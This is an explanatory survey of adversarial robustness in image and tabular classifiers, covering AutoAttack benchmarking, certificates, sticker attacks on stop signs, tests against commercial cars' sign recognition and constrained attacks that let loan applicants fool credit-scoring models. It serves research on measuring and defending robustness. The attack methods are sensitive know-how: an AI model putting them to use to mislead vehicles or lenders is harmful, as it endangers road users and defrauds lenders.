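- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, based on the correct class's lead over its nearest rival divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, this ratio is 2/4. It is still 2/4 after someone multiplies every score by 100, so the trick described above no longer works.
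- FAB looks for the smallest change that takes the image across a decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that bring the model closer to a mistake.

An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this with two of the four attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained model from 2019 classified 46 of the clean images correctly. APGD-CE made it misclassify 19 of those, and APGD-DLR one of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52 per cent. A simple PGD attack on the same images had given 58 per cent.

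The shared test also exposed failures in published work. On a late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, four published defences had clean accuracy of 89 to 94 per cent but robust accuracy between 0 and 1.35 per cent, compared with 0 for a network with no defence. Even sound methods lost a few points. The robust accuracy of TRADES fell from the 56.6 per cent first reported to 53.08 per cent.

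Croce and colleagues restrict which defences can enter their benchmark. A model's gradients with respect to its input must generally be non-zero, its output must be deterministic, and it must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The restrictions exclude some legitimate ideas, but without them defences could defeat a fixed set of attacks much more easily by masking gradients.

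*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool behind RobustBench. Running all four of its attacks on the full test set takes a lot of computing power. Because computing power was limited, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three of the attacks, on a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's, a larger difference than the gap between some neighbouring entries.

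### How a fixed test can overstate robustness

AutoAttack is public and fixed, so a developer can run it on one design after another and keep whichever does best. That design may be more robust, or it may just have a weakness that AutoAttack's four attacks tend to miss. Croce and colleagues call this risk "overadaptation" and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as doubtful. For each model, they want the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any valid attack has produced.

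The difference can change which model ranks first. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, modifies the activations of an already trained network. Bunzel lists one MeanSparse network with an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28 per cent, the highest of any CIFAR-10 model in this setting. In Croce and colleagues' own table, what appears to be the same network has 73.10 per cent and ranks second, behind an unmodified network of the same design with 73.71. The most likely explanation is that a later attack found mistakes that AutoAttack had missed. If so, the apparent improvement of about 1.6 points was really a small loss. A second MeanSparse network in the table is also below its unmodified counterpart, at 68.94 per cent against 71.07.

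Designing an adaptive attack for every model would be safest, but it takes a lot of time, and some teams may do it more skilfully than others. Croce and colleagues argue that a fixed test gives a mostly accurate estimate of robustness for the kinds of model they accept, and they treat adaptive attacks as a complement. This is a reasonable compromise for ranking many similar networks. It is less reassuring for someone who depends on one unusual defence, because a real attacker will study that defence and has no reason to use only the four standard attacks.

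### The record from 2017 to 2024

The following CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are from Croce and colleagues' table and the older copy of the leaderboard. All are for a budget of 8/255, except that Zhang and colleagues used a marginally smaller one, 0.031. The 2023 entry is by Wang and colleagues, who trained on images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The record in the last row is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

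| Model | Extra training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Synthetic images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
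| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in seven years, and clean accuracy rose too. Much of the gain came from data. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one of them with extra photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, and that network's robust accuracy was 8.7 points higher. The rest of their improvement came from larger networks, a smoother activation function, and averaging the network's weights during training.

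The amount of computation grew as well. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues' largest network reached its peak on the standard training images after four hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second over eleven days. They estimate that each training step with a ten-step attack costs nine times as much as an ordinary one. (Ten attack steps might suggest eleven times, but the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights.)

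The record is now more than two years old. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first in June 2026, and the 98 models that Bunzel catalogued the following month all date from 2024 or earlier.

Bunzel's main concern is that robustness papers rarely state how much clean accuracy the robust model loses. The best ordinary classifier in his comparison gets 99.5 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images right, almost six points more than the record holder for robustness. When he matched robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points, and it was 7.9 for the 41 models with an exact match. These averages include many old networks, so they overstate the loss from the best current methods. Another option is to blend an ordinary network with a robust one, as one RobustBench entry does. It gets 95.23 per cent of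 clean images right and has a robust accuracy of 68.06 per cent.

### Scaling, and altered images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the benchmark. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results with a formula of this form:

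loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not, so it sets a floor under the loss. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and a closer resemblance lowers E.

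According to the formula, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the computation they had used, and the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. Guided by this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using no more computation than Wang and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 71.59 per cent, almost a point higher.

It predicts that even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones, robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. This prediction extrapolates a billionfold beyond the computation used for the record network, and a new training method or network design could change the curve. Still, it plausibly explains why no one has beaten the record simply by using more computation.

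Under AutoAttack, the researchers' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that is now outdated, then tried to label the altered versions of those images. The people got about 64 per cent right on average, and GPT-4 got 44 per cent. Each person did at least 21 per cent better on the original versions, so the small size and poor quality of CIFAR-10 photographs cannot explain all of the errors.

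Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had no recognisable object. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. All 727 images were within the L∞ limit, with no colour value more than 8 levels from the original.

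If people labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the level at which the formula flattens out. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent. By this estimate, robust networks are closer to human performance than the leaderboard suggests, and part of their remaining error comes from invalid test images. The min-max formula assumes that altering an image leaves its correct label unchanged, which seems to be false for about 7 per cent of this test set.

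The human evidence is thin, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from three people who all worked on the project. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau could be partly luck. AutoAttack altered these images to fool one network, and an attack on a different network might leave different images without a recognisable object. Excluding a fixed list of images would therefore not repair the benchmark. The attack would have to reject changes that alter what the picture shows, which no norm can do.

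How much scale helps also depends on the attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study, tested models against masks, image corruptions and other changes that a norm ball does not describe. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2 per cent on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues' advice to increase data and model size at a similar rate may therefore apply only to norm-bounded attacks.

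### Certificates and randomised smoothing

An attack can find errors within the norm ball but cannot prove that there are none, so the record score of 73.71 per cent is an upper limit on that network's true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no change within a given distance alters the model's answer. The share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower limit on robust accuracy that no future attack can reduce.

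Randomised smoothing is one way to get certificates for large networks. The defender takes an ordinary classifier, adds random noise to many copies of the input, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. The noise in each coordinate comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier chooses the top class with probability at least p₁ and any other class with probability at most p₂. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

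R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

With two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). The noisy copies can be pictured as a cloud centred on the input. Altering the input moves the cloud, and the answer changes once more than half of the cloud lies in the other class's region. Among all regions that initially contain a share p₁ of the cloud, the one whose share falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If that boundary is at distance d from the input, the initial share is Φ(d/σ), so d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). With any other boundary, the cloud can move at least as far before the answer changes, so no alteration smaller than R can change it, whatever the network has learned.

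For example, with σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p₁ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, which covers the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses in a separate ranking. The L∞ budget of 8/255 is much harder to cover. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the L2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The defender can only estimate p₁ by sampling, and even if the classifier gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.95. Doubling σ to 0.5 would make a radius of 1.74 possible, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, and the classifier would still have to give the same answer for more than 99.97 per cent of the copies.

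This calculation applies only to smoothing, but Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2020 that certified defences in general did not yet match the robust accuracy of adversarial training. A certificate also has the same limitation as the norm ball it covers. If the ball around a photograph of a horse includes an image that looks like a different animal, the certificate guarantees that the model will still classify that image as a horse.

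### What a leaderboard score says about a deployed system

A shared test lets researchers settle questions that separate experiments leave open. Rice and colleagues had concluded that PGD training, stopped at the right moment, was as good as TRADES. Gowal and colleagues compared the two using early stopping and the same strong attacks, and TRADES scored about one point higher with extra data (59.45 against 58.41 per cent) and without it (51.91 against 50.80). Results from ten repetitions of PGD training varied by only about a quarter of a point, so this small difference is probably real.

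The test also makes large surveys much easier, because researchers don't need a separate attack for each model. Hoak, Li and McDaniel ran AutoAttack on 144 models to see whether models that process images more like people do are also more robust, and found only a weak overall correlation.

A robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent means that for 7,371 of 10,000 small photographs, the standard attacks, with full access to the network, found no image within 8 levels of the original that changed the correct answer. A low score is a serious warning for any image classifier whose pixels an attacker can edit directly, but a high score is weaker evidence that a deployed system is robust, even to changes that involve no attacker. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained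 networks classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the wider set of corruptions that includes this fog.

All mistakes also lower the score equally, so calling a truck an automobile counts as much as calling it a frog, but the operator of a real system would usually care which mistake an attacker can cause. Because the score is an average over images, it can understate the danger from an attacker who is free to choose the image. If an attack works on 26 per cent of photographs, an attacker with ten unrelated photographs to try has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one.

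## Road signs and other image changes that a norm does not describe

A norm ball approximates the set of changes that should not affect a model's answer, but it can leave out changes that make no difference to what a picture shows. If a camera moves slightly, so that a black letter on a white sign lands one pixel further left, the pixels along the letter's edges change by almost the full range from black to white. That change is far outside the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, as are most changes caused by rotation, snow or stickers. A norm ball can also include changes that do alter what a picture shows, as happened with the CIFAR-10 photographs that people could no longer label correctly.

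### Why no budget removes both errors

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that adjusting the budget cannot cure both errors at once. They compare the model with an *oracle*, which gives the true label of any input and in practice is a group of people. Within a budget ε, a model can then fail in two ways:

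- It is too *sensitive* if its answer changes when the true label has not. This is the usual adversarial example.
- It is too *invariant* if its answer stays the same when the true label has changed.

For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that changes its true label, and suppose that some larger change preserves the label. A model trained with a budget below ε* may still fail on the larger change, which lies outside the ball. If the budget is above ε*, the ball contains a picture of another class, which a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball must misclassify.

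The conflict disappears only if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Norms are far from meeting this condition. In one illustration by Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm is invisible.

Finding a distance that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, a program could store one labelled picture of each class, give any new picture the label of the nearest one, and never make a mistake.

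### Digits that people relabelled

The argument shows that excessive invariance can happen, but not how often. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset where networks could then withstand attacks with large budgets. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training image of a different digit (allowing small rotations and shifts), and changed the test digit to look more like that image while staying within the budget. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

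Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the labels given to the image were the same new digit.

| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| L∞ budget of 0.3, by program | 21 |
| L∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| L∞ budget of 0.4, by program | 37 |
| L∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88 |
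| As few pixels as possible (about 26 on average), by program | 55 |

The networks' classifications mostly stayed the same. Among the digits that the program had successfully altered at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new human label 33 per cent of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did.

Even a network with a certified guarantee often disagreed with people about altered digits. It was proven to classify at least 87 per cent of test digits correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time but the human labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it covers only the original labels, which were no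 longer right for many of these digits.

Training with a larger budget made this excessive invariance worse. A network this invariant can still do well on the test set because MNIST digits are clean and centred, so crude clues work. The number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, for example, though it would help little with handwriting in general. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images reduced the excessive invariance, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary one.

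These experiments provide less evidence about photographs. A budget of 0.4 is 102 out of 255 brightness levels, almost thirteen times the CIFAR-10 benchmark's budget of 8. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Their argument is therefore strongest against plans to raise the benchmark's budget. Bartoldson and colleagues' later count of invalid images is better evidence at 8/255.

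### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who wants to mislead a car can rarely edit its camera images but can easily reach a road sign. The attacker can alter only the sign's surface, not the background, and the alteration has to work from many distances and angles as the car approaches. The camera might not pick up a change as faint as the one in the panda picture. But the attacker can make large changes to part of the sign, because people are used to seeing graffiti.

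In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether black and white stickers could make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They built two networks and had full access to both. The first classified 17 kinds of US sign with a clean accuracy of 91 per cent. The second used a German collection of signs, with its stop signs replaced by US ones, and reached 95.7 per cent.

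In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving test, they filmed it with a phone mounted in a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 miles an hour, and they classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to the intended speed limit.

| Alteration | Network | Stationary (%) | Driving (%) |
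|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | US | 100 | 84.8 |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | German | 80 | 87.5 |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | US | 66.7 | – |

The US network often had low confidence in its predictions. With the abstract stickers, its confidence in the speed limit ranged from 37 to 79 per cent, and at close range "stop" sometimes scored almost as high.

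The tests also left out parts of a real system. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image by hand, so the networks always received a well-framed sign. With looser cropping, the US network classified the sign as the intended speed limit 70 per cent of the time on average, and the German network 60 per cent, although they gave some wrong answer 90 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively.

A car must also find the sign in the scene before naming it, which is the job of a *detector*. Other researchers objected almost at once in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign, and also reports that the original attack failed against the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of the attack could fool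 detectors too.

### The same attacks on commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), another team claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. The team reported that its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's perception system in real driving conditions. This result doesn't establish how many other systems would fail.

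Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether three published attacks could keep four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024 from displaying a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour limit. The attacks, which included the method of Eykholt and colleagues, had already worked on networks other than the ones they were designed for. Because carmakers keep their software secret, the team designed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped that it would carry over to the cars.

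Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car and a stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks carried over to an unfamiliar network.

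The published rates did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed in all ten of its combinations here. The method of Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent, but produced one of the two successes.

Part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. These three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, a design the researchers call *spatial memorization*.

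If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a sign. An attack that has a 0.9 probability of hiding the sign each time succeeds all ten times with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once, so even with a probability of 0.1 each time it succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the actual figures would differ. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

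Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would classify a sign by majority vote across frames. An attack that works on 85 per cent of frames easily wins that vote, but a car with memory may still store the correct sign from the remaining 15 per cent.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. The one car on which attacks worked stored its signs, while the one car that did not store them resisted all six attacks on it. Differences in the networks or their training data probably matter too, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

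The test conditions also limit the conclusion. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. From about 50 metres away, a car at that speed has roughly 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than five at 25 miles an hour, so hiding a sign might be easier on a real road. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. No one designed an attack for these particular cars, so the results are good news about three published methods but much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do by buying the car and experimenting on it.

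Wang and colleagues reran old attacks and changed what counts as a successful attack. In their test, an attack fails if the car displays the right sign when the driver needs it, either before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is that display, and the domain is whatever someone could attach to a sign, seen from every position on the approach. An L∞ score covers neither the target nor the domain, and the share of misread frames covers only the domain.

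### Training over a model of natural variation

Signs also change without any attacker, when snow falls or the light fades. A chapter of Robey's thesis, first released as *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), adapts adversarial training to such changes. Its objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

Here G is a *model of natural variation*, a function that turns the image x into the same scene under other conditions. The variable δ sets those conditions, and Δ is the set of values δ can take. If G(x, δ) is x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, this is the standard min-max formula. For rotation, δ can be a single angle. Nobody can write down a formula for snow, so Robey trains a generator network on two sets of images, such as clear and snowy ones, to convert the first kind into the second.

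The attacker now searches over the settings of G instead of thousands of pixel values, and a simple search may be enough. One of Robey's algorithms tries several random values of δ for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Another follows the gradient with respect to δ, much as PGD does with respect to the pixels. A third trains on random values of δ without looking for the one with the highest loss.

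In one experiment, Robey trained networks to read house numbers in low-contrast photographs and tested them on high-contrast ones. Ordinary training and PGD training both gave slightly over 30 per cent accuracy, while training with the model of variation gave almost 60. On traffic signs, networks trained with light snow were up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives in heavier snow.

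The comparison favours the new method. The PGD networks used a budget of 0.3, which is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 benchmark's and a poor choice for colour photographs. The generator had also learned from high-contrast images, which the competing networks never saw. Robey acknowledges that the competing methods were designed for a different kind of robustness. Still, a gain of almost 30 points suggests that information about the expected change helps more than protection against every small change.

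The method needs a new generator G for each kind of change, and it still assumes that changing the image does not change its label. This is easy to check for a rotation of a few degrees. But a learned generator can produce an image that its label no longer fits, for example by adding enough snow to cover a sign completely.

### Training against several changes at once

Researchers who prefer a common metric can broaden it by training and testing every model against many kinds of change, instead of giving each domain its own set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. For each training image, they ran one attack per kind of change, then trained on either the most damaging result or all of them. The computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

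They first proved that success is sometimes impossible, using Tsipras and colleagues' data model of one reliable first feature and many weak ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an L∞ budget of 0.06 was enough to reverse all the weak features but not the first. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can reverse the first feature but not all the weak ones, because changing the first from +1 to −1 uses exactly 2, while reversing all the weak features would require 600.

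After the L∞ attack, the first feature of an example of class +1 usually points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. An example of class −1 looks the same after the L1 attack, because the attacker has switched its first feature to +1 and left the weak ones alone. A classifier has to treat the two alike, so any accuracy it gains on one is lost on the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50 per cent, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

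Results on real images were less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, half the benchmark's budget, together with either L1 changes or rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, when the attacker can use whichever kind of change works better on each image.

| Network trained against | L∞ or L1 attack | L∞ or rotation attack |
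|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other change only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both | 61.1 | 65.7 |

The L∞ network had a robust accuracy of 71.0 per cent under L∞ attacks alone, but this predicted little about its robustness to the other two threats. Robustness carried over better from L1 to L∞, since the L1 network still classified 53.4 per cent of images correctly under L∞ attacks. The rotation network classified none correctly under those attacks. Training against both L∞ and L1 attacks recovered most of the loss, but the resulting 61.1 per cent is still below the 66.2 per cent that Tramèr and Boneh calculate would be possible if the two did not conflict.

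Results on MNIST were worse, even though its images are simpler. Separate networks could resist L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, but a single network trained against all three had a robust accuracy of only 52 per cent once the researchers added attacks that use no gradients. The cause was the brightness threshold that Mądry and colleagues had found in their robust MNIST network. Pixels below the threshold have a gradient of zero, which masks the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks would otherwise follow.

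Attackers can also combine changes. When Tramèr and Boneh divided one budget between a smaller rotation and weaker L∞ noise, the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained against both fell from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent. The corresponding MNIST figure fell from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. A model can therefore do well against each change separately and still do much worse against combinations of them.

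### Attacks that nobody trained for

No training set can cover every change, so another way to broaden the common metric is to test models on attacks that their developers did not use. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built such a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which includes four new attacks on models that classify ImageNet photographs. They concluded that L∞ tests measure robustness too narrowly and that the defences of the time offered little protection against unforeseen attacks. Tramèr and Boneh cite similar findings on ImageNet, where networks trained against one of the three norms were not robust to the other two. These defences are now old, and robustness sometimes carries over better, as it did between gradient-based attacks on loan data.

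A suite like ImageNet-UA keeps scores comparable. But as with AutoAttack, developers can adapt to the attacks once they are public, so they are no longer unforeseen.

There is also more than one way to combine the results into one score. Tramèr and Boneh report both the average accuracy over the attacks and the accuracy when the attacker picks the best attack for each image, which they consider the more natural measure for security. The two measures can rank networks differently. For L∞ changes and rotations on CIFAR-10, the rotation network has a slightly higher average accuracy than the L∞ network (41.3 per cent against 40.0), but its accuracy falls to zero when the attacker can choose, while the L∞ network's falls to 8.7 per cent.

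## Credit scoring when applicants can alter some features

Attacks on images, including those that put stickers on a road sign, change pixel values, which all measure brightness. A loan file mixes dollars, percentages, counts and categories, so a single limit on the size of changes means something different in each field. Applicants cannot alter some fields, and others are calculated from the rest.

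### Why a norm ball fits a loan file badly

Researchers usually handle the different units by rescaling each field so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Niewzwaag and colleagues did this with 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors. Before they removed outliers, annual incomes in the data ran from zero to about $8.7 million, although half of the borrowers earned $64,000 or less. On that scale, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets an applicant add about $870,000 to their income. If the highest income were $250,000, the same budget would allow only $25,000. The size of the permitted lie therefore depends on the highest income in the data rather than on what a loan officer would believe.

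Categorical features cause a different problem. Models usually represent the purpose of a loan with *one-hot encoding*, which has one column per purpose and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a loan with 0.9 in the car column and 0.1 in the wedding column, which no applicant could submit. Switching from one purpose to the other takes a budget of 1, but that budget also lets every numerical field take any value in its range.

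A ball also allows changes that break the rules linking fields. In the Lending Club data, the number of open credit accounts ranged from 0 to 90 and the total number of accounts from 2 to 151. Suppose an applicant has 8 open accounts out of 17. With a budget of 0.1, an attack can raise the first number by 9 and lower the second by 14, leaving the applicant with 17 open accounts out of a total of 3, which is impossible.

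Shrinking the budget does not solve this. A loan's monthly instalment is determined by its amount, interest rate and term, so borrowing $12,000 over 36 months at 13.33 per cent costs about $406 a month. The instalments in the data ran from $16 to $1,534, so even a budget of 0.01 lets an attack change the instalment by $15 without changing the amount, rate or term. The altered file looks ordinary, but no real loan with those terms could have that instalment.

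Computed fields also restrict the attacker in ways that a norm ball does not capture. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* that in fraud detection, the data an attacker can manipulate is processed in complex ways before it reaches the model. The same happens in lending. An applicant who overstates their income also lowers the debt-to-income ratio that the lender computes. To model a realistic attack, one has to change what the applicant enters and then recompute every field that depends on it.

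### Searching for applications that obey the rules

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked the system that a major bank used to assess overdraft requests. Standard attacks produced many altered requests that fooled the model, but all of them broke the bank's rules and could not have occurred in practice. The researchers then designed a search for requests that would fool the model, obey the rules and obtain as large an overdraft as possible, and it found thousands of valid attacks. After they retrained the system on these examples, the attack failed. The study is good evidence that a working credit system can have feasible adversarial examples, but weaker evidence for the defence, because the retrained system had already seen examples from the same attack.

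TabularBench (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a public benchmark that applies this kind of test to more than 200 models. Its constrained adaptive attack (CAA) combines a gradient method with a search.

The gradient method, CAPGD, is a version of PGD that also measures how badly a file breaks each rule. For the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts, a natural measure is the excess, which is 14 for the impossible applicant above and zero for any valid one. CAPGD searches for changes that raise the model's loss while keeping these violations low, and it repairs some of them by projection.

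Some rules provide no gradient to follow, such as a rule that a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months, with no valid values in between. The second method, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm, which does not need gradients. It keeps a population of altered files, combines and mutates them to make new ones, and retains those that do best on three goals: fooling the model, staying close to the original, and obeying the rules. In the benchmark, it runs for 100 rounds and produces 100 new files in each.

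Simonetto and colleagues attack only the files that matter to the defender, which for loans are those of borrowers who later defaulted and whom the model correctly rejects. If an altered file breaks a rule, the benchmark discards it and counts the original, correctly rejected file instead. Robust accuracy can therefore never be higher than clean accuracy, which becomes important in the Lending Club study below.

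### How five kinds of network did on loan data

The benchmark's credit dataset, LCLD, contains about 1.2 million Lending Club loans, a fifth of which ended in default. Simonetto and colleagues list 28 features and nine non-linear constraints. In their appendix, they count ten constraints, and they count 47 features, probably because one-hot encoding splits categorical features into several columns. They treat 19 features as fixed because Lending Club controls them, and they keep the rest within the range seen in the training data.

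The table shows the results for five network designs, in per cent. The test covers only defaulters, so "clean" is the share that the model rejects when nobody alters any features, and "robust" is the share that it still rejects under CAA.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
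| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the five networks were within about three points of one another on clean files but more than 50 points apart under attack, so a lender choosing by clean accuracy would not have seen this difference. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN far more robust, hardly helped VIME, and made STG and TabNet much worse. Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in all cases, but in their own figures it fell for STG and TabNet on loans, and for STG on a hospital dataset, from 50.3 to 45.2 per cent.

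The collapse of STG and TabNet is partly due to the cut-off that turns each applicant's credit score into an approval or a rejection. The *ROC AUC* measures the quality of the scores without a cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. After adversarial training, TabNet approved everyone, but its ROC AUC had fallen only from 0.722 to 0.656. STG's fell from 0.709 to 0.679. Both models still ranked borrowers much better than chance, so a stricter cut-off would have rejected some of the defaulters, though it is unknown whether an attack would have reversed those rejections.

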